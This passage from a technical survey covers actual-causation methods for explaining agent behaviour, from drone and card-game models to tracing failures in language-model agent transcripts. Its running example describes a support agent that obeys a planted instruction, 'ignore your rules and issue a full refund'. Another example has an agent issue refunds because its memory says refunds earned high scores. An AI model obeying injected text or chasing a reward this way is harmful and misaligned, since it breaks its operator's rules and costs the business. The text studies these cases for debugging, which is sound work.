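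In the other study, 199 people rated how explanations affected their trust and understanding, and whether the explanations were necessary. The researchers told some of them to imagine they were passengers with no control over the car, and others that they were drivers who could take over by pressing a key. Each person saw eight clips, each with one explanation. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations from future states. Ratings of trust, understanding and necessity were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.77. The drivers also said whether they would take over after reading an explanation. They were least likely to do so when it mentioned state features, and generally most likely when it mentioned rewards.

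In both studies, the car followed a policy that the researchers had calculated from a known decision model. The comparison with Shapley values shows that MeanRESP can also find causes for a trained network's outputs. However, neither study tested how such explanations would affect the people who use these networks.

### When one input affects another

MeanRESP models state features as independent of one another, although a storm might well drain a drone's battery by making it fly into the wind. Suppose this happened today, so that $B = S \lor U_B$ with $U_B = 0$. Without the storm, the battery would have been full and the drone would have taken the short route, so the storm passes the but-for test by itself. Under the 2015 version, the storm is then a cause on its own, and the pair of storm and low battery is no longer minimal.

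Strobel and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, uses the 2015 version to find causes of this kind for a neural network's predictions. It requires the network and a causal model of the network's inputs with only binary variables, and it assumes that the causal model is correct.

Their running example is a network that estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network estimates the risk at 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high. High expenses are a cause of the high estimate, because lowering them reduces it to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only under the contingency that unsecured exposure is held at its actual value. Otherwise, in this applicant's causal model, removing the negative cashflow would create an unsecured exposure,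 which would keep the risk high.

With 28 variables, an exhaustive search would have to consider about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of a candidate cause and a contingency. Strobel and colleagues avoid trying them one at a time:

1. They change the candidate cause and leave open whether each other variable follows its equation or stays at its actual value.
2. They calculate a range that must contain the network's output whichever way these choices go.
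3. If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, they have settled all the remaining combinations at once. If not, they decide the matter for one variable and calculate two narrower ranges.

They prove that this finds every minimal cause, along with a smallest contingency for each. On artificial test problems with 20 variables, it took a median of 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for an exhaustive search. It finished every problem with up to 28 variables within the three-minute limit, but none with 34. The size of the network barely affected the time, so the number of inputs is the main obstacle. In the food-assistance case study, where a network was trained to flag households for review, finding the causes of each flag took a median of 4.6 seconds.

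When Strobel and colleagues ignored the links between inputs in the artificial problems, they found 59% more causes but only a third of the true minimal ones. Like the drone's pair, about three quarters of what they found would have worked as a cause but contained something unnecessary.

The tests used trained networks that made predictions but didn't act. The method should still apply to a single choice by an agent that picks between two actions, since its policy is then also a network that sorts inputs into two classes. The agent's inputs would have to be reducible to a few dozen yes-or-no variables, which rules out camera images.

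### Causes among several agents

According to Nashed and colleagues, neither their framework nor the methods they compare it with can explain why an action with uncertain results turned out as it did. Explaining this requires a model of the world as well as the policy. If several agents were involved, the explanation also requires a model of how they responded to one another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build such a model for agents that each see only part of the situation.

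At each step $t$, their model has variables for the state of the world and for each agent's observation $O$, information state $I$ and action $A$. The information state is whatever the agent bases its choice on, such as its memory of earlier observations. For agent $i$,

$$I_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t-1},\, A_{i,t-1},\, O_{i,t},\, U_{i,t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = h(I_{i,t},\, U'_{i,t}),$$

where the $U$ terms contain the randomness. Only actions can be causes in their account, so a blocked landing pad could never be a cause of a late parcel.

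Their objection to the 2015 version rests on a story about a bodyguard and an assassin. The bodyguard puts an antidote into either a man's water or his wine. The assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the man dies.

The assassin's choice was clearly a cause. Under the 2015 version, the bodyguard's choice was also a cause, because the man survives if we hold the poison in the wine, where it actually was, and move the antidote there. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this wrong because the bodyguard had no control over whether the man died. Had he put the antidote into the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Appealing to normality doesn't help, because if it is abnormal for this assassin to choose the same drink as the bodyguard, no contingency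 is left in which the man survives, and nobody's action was a cause.

A simple but-for test can instead include too much in the cause. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will do so at the second chance unless the water is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first. To save the victim, we would have to stop him from poisoning the water at either chance, so the but-for cause consists of both his actual choices, poisoning it at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second. But it is odd to say that the victim died partly because the assassin didn't poison the water at the second chance.

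The definition of Triantafyllou and colleagues begins with a but-for cause, which may contain several actions, and splits it in two. Suppose that changing the actions in $A$ to $a'$ and those in $W$ to $w'$ prevents the outcome, and that no smaller set of actions would be enough. Then $A$ is the cause and $W$ is the contingency if

$$[A \leftarrow a',\, W \leftarrow w']\ \text{leaves } I_{i,t} \text{ as it was for each action in } A \text{ and changes it for each action in } W.$$

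An action is thus part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when it made the choice. In the story with two chances, the assassin's later decision depended on whether the water was already poisoned, so that decision becomes a contingency and only the poisoning is a cause. In the story with the antidote, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the man. Any set that also includes the bodyguard's action is larger than necessary, so the bodyguard's action is not part of the cause.

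This definition also gives the right answer for the self-driving car with a backup monitor. To prevent the stop, we have to make the policy not brake and keep the monitor from stepping in. The monitor would have had different information in that case, so its inaction is a contingency and the policy's braking is the cause.

The objection is persuasive if we want to decide who was responsible for the death, but weaker if we want to explain how the man died, because the bodyguard's choice determined which drink killed him.

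Neural networks would make the definition harder to apply. An agent's information state might be a network's internal memory of everything it has seen, and any earlier change in the episode is likely to alter that memory at least slightly. Under a literal reading of the definition, almost every later action would then be a contingency, even if the agent had learned nothing relevant. Someone would have to decide which differences in memory are important.

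### Who was responsible

Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score can be extended to agents. An agent's score is the highest value of $m/k$ over all the causes it took part in, where $m$ is the number of its own actions in the cause and $k$ is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that an agent can lower this score by having a worse policy. For example, an assassin who poisons the water at his first chance scores 1 if he would not have used his second chance, but 1/2 if he would have, because his own later action is then added to the contingency.

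They therefore leave an agent's own actions out of the contingency when they count, and average over causes instead of taking the highest value:

$$\frac{\sum_c b_c\, m_c/k_c}{\sum_c b_c}, \qquad k_c = |A_c| + |W_c| - w_c.$$

Here $c$ runs over every combination of a cause, a contingency and the changes that would have prevented the outcome. $w_c$ is the number of the agent's own actions in the contingency, and the weights $b_c$ determine which combinations count and how much. Both assassins now score 1. The choice of weights is open and affects the result. In one card game that ended in a draw, responsibility shifted from one player to the other as the weights took more information into account.

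That game was a team version of Goofspiel. In each round, the players see a prize card and each plays a card from their hand. The team with the higher total wins the prize. Triantafyllou and colleagues looked for the causes of a team's failure to win in 50 games for each deck size from four to eight cards. They considered only causes that, with their contingencies, involved at most four actions. Even so, a five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of cause and contingency. For example, one player could have won the game for the team by playing a 1 or a 2 in the first round instead of a 5.

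With six cards, the two players on the team take a total of 12 actions. In most of these games, the 2015 version included at least two actions in its causes that the new definition would treat as contingencies, and the but-for test included at least three. Most of the games had 13 or more causes under the 2015 version, at least four of which were larger than necessary once the contingency was counted. Correcting for such differences changed the players' responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method. One of the corrections, removing the causes with unnecessary actions, changed Chockler and Halpern's score in only one of 250 games.

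These figures show that the definitions often disagree in practice, but they can't show which one is right, because Triantafyllou and colleagues count violations of principles they proposed themselves.

The players in these experiments followed simple rules written by the researchers rather than trained policies. The method needs a full causal model of the game, every player's policy, and the outcomes of all the random draws. Where a replay depends on chance, the experiments use the same Gumbel-Max assumption as Tsirtsis and colleagues. The search tries every alternative set of actions, which wouldn't be practical in a long episode.

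### Causes of failure in systems with chance

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* drops the requirement that all the random draws be known. It uses Fenton-Glynn's definition, under which a cause must raise the probability of its effect. It models the system as a Markov chain, which is a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. The chain can't contain loops. Engineers can estimate it by running the system many times and counting how often each state follows another.

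The method's task is to find a description of some states that counts as a cause of a given failure. One example is Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley tries to reach a flag on top of a hill. After the first step, the car is equally likely to be in either of two states. In one it is at position 0.3 with a speed of 0.01 and is accelerating. In the other it is at position 0.4 with a speed of 0.03 and isn't accelerating. The probability that the car passes through the first of these states and then fails is

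$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.345,$$

while the probability that it fails without passing through it is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Because 0.345 is higher, being in that state is a cause of failure.

Both figures are measured from the start of the run, so they depend partly on how often the car gets into each state. If it got into the first state on only 10% of runs, the figures would be 0.069 and 0.27, and by this calculation that state would no longer be a cause. Yet the car would still fail 69% of the time from it, and only 30% of the time from the other state.

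The example also doesn't start from a failure that has happened. The definition requires only that the cause and the effect could occur together with some probability. This may be more useful to an engineer who wants to prevent failures, but it makes the result closer to a type-level claim than to a claim about what caused one recorded crash.

The method writes the chain, the failure and the definition as constraints. The unknown is a function that specifies which states belong to the cause. A constraint solver either finds such a function or proves that no cause exists. Because large chains are hard for solvers to handle, an improved version first merges similar states into groups. Any cause it finds in the smaller chain is also a cause in the original. If it finds none, it splits the groups and tries again. This made the search up to 95% more efficient.

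The case studies concern the causes of safety violations in Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and a simulated F-16 with an autopilot. The autopilot uses model predictive control, so it plans each move with a model of the aircraft instead of following a trained policy. But the method would work the same way for a trained policy, because the chain describes only what the whole system does. For the same reason, a cause that the method finds does not necessarily explain how the controller works.

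### Learning causes from observations

Chuck and colleagues try to find actual causes without being given a model of the world. They look for what affected what in an agent's environment, such as whether a robot or something else moved a block, not why a policy chose an action. Their work is meant to help agents learn, so it isn't an explanation method, though it could supply part of an explanation of an outcome.

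Chuck and colleagues avoid counting the distant obstacle as a cause of the block's movement by looking for independence that holds only in certain situations. As long as nothing is in the block's path, its next position depends only on the robot and the block, wherever the obstacle is. In that case, the obstacle is not what they call a functional actual cause. This serves the same purpose as a normality ranking, but it relies on how objects affect one another rather than on anyone's opinion about which situations are normal.

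Their algorithm learns from recorded observations which variables mattered in which situations. Their definition agreed with the accepted answers on a set of standard examples from the literature on actual causation. In simulated environments with continuous positions and speeds, the algorithm identified causes significantly more accurately than earlier rules of thumb. In the case of the drone's late parcel, such a method might show from flight records that the blocked landing pad delayed the delivery and that another drone nearby did not. The operator would still need to examine the drone's network to find out why the drone took the longer route.

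## Tracing the causes of language-model agents' failures

A language-model agent leaves a more readable record than a drone does. Its transcript contains the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, its calls to tools such as a database or a payment service, and the results. When the agent fails, its developer usually wants to know which step caused the failure, because that is probably the step to fix.

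The step where an agent's failure becomes visible may not be the step that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction, "ignore your rules and issue a full refund". The agent looks up the order, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. It issues the refund at the third step, but it has already made the decision at the second.

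### Judges that read the transcript

Another language model, known as a judge, can read the transcript and try to identify the step, which takes little compute. The Who&When benchmark introduced this task in 2025. It consists of transcripts of failed runs, each labelled with the decisive mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the benchmark defines this mistake counterfactually, as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. But the judge never reruns the agent, so it has to guess what a correction would have done. According to Shah, the best accuracy on the benchmark was only about 14%.

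Newer models do better on some transcripts than on others. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each put the question directly to five recent large models. The table shows how often the models found the right step.

| Transcripts | Models in Su and colleagues | Models in Zheng and colleagues |
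|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated (9 steps on average) | 11–22% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted (29 steps on average) | 3–12% | 25–39% |
| Who&When Pro | 53–72% | Not tested |

The two groups tested different models, so the columns don't measure progress over time. Zheng and colleagues' hand-crafted results are also all multiples of 1/28, so one more correct answer would have added 3.6 percentage points.

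*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor from 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, replayed the first part of each exactly, inserted an error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if it then failed. The inserted error passes the but-for test because the original run succeeded without it. This is better evidence than a reader's opinion, although an agent whose actions are partly random might sometimes have failed from the same point without the error.

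But inserted errors can be easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words of one step at a time. It found the error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another agent. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step reported that the book wasn't there. The classifier still identifies the step with the error, even though it never compares steps and so can't detect the contradiction.

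In 310 of ALFAgent's 311 runs, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, which was another clue to the error's location. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, weren't relying on this clue and lost at most 9 points, but they had found the error in fewer than 60% of the runs before the change.

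On another benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao compared inserted errors with mistakes that agents made themselves. A classifier that read only the words in the current turn found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%, respectively. The two kinds of error came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a high score on inserted errors does not guarantee a high score on natural ones.

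This is also a reason for caution about Zheng and colleagues' main finding, that language models' internal activations contain more information about failures than their answers do. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to recognise the decisive step. A probe on a small Qwen model found it in 48% of the algorithm-generated transcripts, while the same model named it only 14% of the time with the best of three prompts. But a probe may also learn what mistakes in one benchmark tend to look like. On AFTraj, a similar probe found 78% of the inserted errors but only 31% of the natural ones.

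Some failed runs have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replay to check, at every point in 596 failed runs, whether the correct remaining actions could still have completed the task. In 66 runs, success was possible until some step made it impossible. No single step did this in the other 530. If an agent gives up on a task it could still finish, a benchmark can mark the moment when it gave up, but this is a labelling convention.

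### Redrawing one step

Shah's method reruns the agent instead of asking a judge. It treats the run as a structural causal model,

$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), \ldots, (a_n, o_n), y],$$

where $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$, $o_k$ is the result that the tool returns, and $y$ is a score for the outcome. The agent draws each action at random from its policy, based on the state $s_k$, which comprises its instructions, its tools and all the messages so far. To measure the effect of step $k$, the method proceeds as follows:

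1. It keeps every step before $k$ as it was.
2. It has the same model choose a new action at step $k$, in exactly the same state.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end, choosing every later action afresh.
4. It repeats this many times and counts how often the run still fails.

For a run that failed, the effect is

$$1 - P\bigl(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{redraw } a_k)\bigr),$$

together with a confidence interval. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to a different model. AgenTracer, an earlier system by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), replaces an action with a correct one instead. That tests whether the right action would have saved the run, while redrawing tests how likely the agent was to save it unaided.

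Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose the support agent decides at the second step whether to give a refund, and gives one in half of all reruns from that step. If we redraw the first step, in which it looks up the order, it has to decide again, so half of these reruns also end without a refund and the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Once the agent has decided to give a refund, redrawing the third step almost always leads to a refund again, so the method correctly picks out the decision.

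The rule can also pick out a missed chance to repair the damage. If the agent noticed its mistake and cancelled the refund in 20% of reruns from the last step, the point of commitment would be the polite confirmation. Who&When's definition instead selects the earliest step whose correction would have been enough, which might be the decision. A developer trying to prevent bad refunds needs to know about the decision, while one designing a final check would be more interested in the confirmation.

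Blaming a single step is wrong when two steps cause a failure together. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model in which the run fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so its effect is $1-0.3^2=0.91$. Redrawing the second step alone has an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total of 0.91, and the point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step.

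Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values. Here $v(C)$ is the probability of failure when we hold the steps in $C$ at their actual actions and redraw the others. Holding neither of the first two steps gives 0.09, holding one gives 0.3, and holding both gives 1. The exact value for either step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3-0.09)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.3)=0.455.$$

The software estimated 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about 0 for the third, which had no influence. This shows that the calculation works when the answer is known. Shah's only other numerical test also used an artificial three-step model, so there is no evidence yet of how accurate the method is on real failures. The method also needs tools that can safely be run many times, which rules out a live payment service.

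A successful rerun doesn't necessarily show where the fault was. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studied failures in which the software between a language model and its tools changed a command. Redrawing a step still produced a success in 12 of 67 such cases, presumably because the model found another way to do the task. In those 12 cases, both the altered command and the agent's choice may pass the but-for test, but the developer would want to fix the software. A judge that read the whole transcript blamed the language model for 97 of 102 failures, because a transcript doesn't show what the tool received.

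### What led to an action that was not an error

A method that starts from a failure can't explain questionable actions that do no visible harm. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that immediately issues a refund when a customer asks about a delayed shipment. The customer may be delighted, and nothing in the transcript counts as an error, but the company would like to know why the agent did it. The agent issues the refund because its memory records that earlier refunds earned high scores.

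To find such influences, they divide the transcript into components, such as a user's message, a thought or a tool's result. They reveal these to the model one at a time and calculate how much each raises the probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}).$$

Within a component that has a high score, they then score each sentence $s$. They add the drop in log probability when they remove the sentence to the change when the model sees nothing but that sentence. If $C$ is the transcript up to and including the component, the probability given the whole of $C$ cancels out:

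$$\phi(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

In one example, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component is an earlier message in which the user reported buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice. The highest-scoring sentence in that message says the laptop helped the user earn $800.

The sentence scores handle redundancy better than the but-for test does. Suppose that a language model flies the delivery drone and reads a message with three sentences, about the storm, the low battery and the parcel's colour. It takes the longer route with probability 0.9 if it reads about a storm or a low battery, and 0.1 otherwise. The probability is 0.9 with the storm sentence alone and also 0.9 with only the other two sentences, so the storm sentence scores 0, as does the battery sentence. The probability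 is 0.1 with the colour sentence alone and 0.9 without it, so its score is $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$. Both causes therefore rank above the irrelevant sentence. But all three scores would be the same if the probability were 0.9 only when the model read about both a storm and a low battery. The operator couldn't tell the two rules apart from these scores, just as she couldn't with Shapley values.

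The component scores are less reliable in such cases. If the storm and the low battery were reported in separate messages, whichever came first would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other would add nothing, even though their order would make no difference to the choice.

Qian and colleagues evaluated their method on eight transcripts they had designed. Five people marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have led to the final action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that removes one sentence at a time. The figures correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference is small. They also measure agreement with readers' judgements of what is plausible. A stronger test would remove the top sentence, rerun the agent from that point and check whether it still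 took the action.

### Replaying the same run

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the situation the agent was really in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should restore the agent and its environment to that point, change only that thing and let the agent continue. They also ask for a "replay certificate", a measurement of how often a restored run with no changes matches the original. They list eight methods that rerun part of an agent's work, including Shah's, and find that none reports this measurement.

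Restoring a saved state exactly does not guarantee that a run will continue as it did before. One experiment used an environment in which tools fail at random, and replaced the language model with a program that followed fixed rules, so that any difference between runs had to come from the environment. The 24 states saved in the middle of runs were restored byte for byte, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of them when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

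The saved states didn't include the position in the computer's stream of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored this position, all 24 runs matched the original at both failure rates.

Comparing restored copies with one another, a common check, would have missed the problem. Five copies of each state, restored in the same way, agreed in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. The error showed up only in a comparison with the original run. It never changed the final grade, because the program retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might change its plan after a failed call, but nobody has measured how often this would change the outcome.

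Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. All 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. Shah's software measures how often replayed actions match the originals, but Shah's paper does not give the rate.

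How exact the replay must be depends on the claim. Shah's effects concern how often runs fail from a certain point onward, so the replay can use new random draws as long as the probabilities stay the same. But claims about what would have happened in one particular run, including claims about actual causes, also depend on that run's draws, as in the example of the patient who might have had a different treatment.

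The restored world also has to be consistent with the change we make. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, and we want to know whether this caused a later failure. If we only remove the deletion from the transcript, the file is still missing, and the agent is in a situation that could never have arisen. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the event or changing the transcript and the world together.

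### When a later step would have done the same

Even with perfect replay, redrawing a step is a but-for test on the probability of the outcome, so it has the usual trouble with preemption, in which a backup would have produced the same result. Consider a support agent with two steps. In the first, it reads a message with a planted instruction and may issue a refund. In the second, it reviews the case and, if there has been no refund, usually issues one, because the instruction is still in the conversation. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be 1 if the agent issues a refund at that step, and let $Y$ be 1 if the customer gets one:

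$$A_1 = U_1, \qquad A_2 = U_2 \land \lnot A_1, \qquad Y = A_1 \lor A_2.$$

Suppose $U_1$ is 1 with probability 0.5 and $U_2$ is 1 with probability 0.98. Today the agent issued the refund at the first step and closed the case at the second.

If we redraw the first step and let the agent continue, the customer gets a refund with probability $0.5+0.5\times 0.98=0.99$, so the effect of the first step is only 0.01. If the developer does this 20 times, there is an 82% chance that every run ends with a refund. Redrawing the second step has no effect, because the refund has already gone out. The developer would probably conclude that neither step mattered, although the first one issued the refund. AXIS, which removes a vehicle and simulates everything that follows, has the same weakness.

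The benchmarks can't expose this problem. Under Who&When's definition, the run has no decisive step, because correcting either step alone would still have left the customer with a refund. Who&When Pro contains only runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure, so a judge could get a perfect score on it without handling any error that a backup would have made anyway.

Halpern's 2015 definition gives the right answer, as it did for the self-driving car. If we hold the second step at "no refund" and remove the refund from the first step, the customer gets nothing, so the first step was a cause.

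Shah's software already does something similar when it calculates Shapley values, because it holds some steps, including later ones, at their actual actions. In this example the probabilities would be as follows.

| Steps held at their actual actions | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 0.50 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value of the first step is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.99)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.50)=0.255$. The second step's is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.50-0.99)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1)=-0.245$, because holding that step at "no refund" disables the backup. So the Shapley values identify the cause that redrawing one step would miss. The last two rows of the table give the test for an actual cause. With the second step held, every rerun in which the agent doesn't issue a refund at the first step ends without a refund.

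Holding later steps fixed is harder with a real agent because someone has to choose which ones to hold. In the earlier example, the support agent decided on a refund at one step and issued it at the next. If we hold the payment at its actual value, the customer gets the refund whatever the agent decided, and the decision seems irrelevant. Halpern's definition therefore lets us try holding different sets of steps. With ten later steps there are 1,024 possible sets, and each may need many reruns.

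We also have to decide what counts as keeping an action the same. When the agent closed the case, it may have written "Your refund is on its way." In a rerun without a refund, this sentence would be false, and a later call that quotes the refund's reference number would fail. It may be enough to hold a simpler variable fixed, such as whether the agent issues a refund at that step, and let the agent choose its words again. Somebody would then have to define that variable and recognise it in the text.

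The steps we don't hold fixed should reuse the original run's random draws. Shah calls this hard when the reruns contain different text, and leaves it for later work. For example, the same random number may select a refund in one conversation and an apology in another.

None of the three papers that rerun an agent or recalculate its probabilities uses Halpern's definitions or responsibility scores. Shah cites Pearl's textbook for the theory of interventions, but not Halpern. Qian and colleagues draw on methods for finding which parts of a text influenced a language model's answer, while Pakhomov and Nijkamp draw on causal inference and on debugging tools that record and replay programs. Strobel and colleagues and the work on fault trees applied Halpern's definitions in 2026, but in both cases someone had already supplied a list of yes-or-no variables and the equations connecting them.
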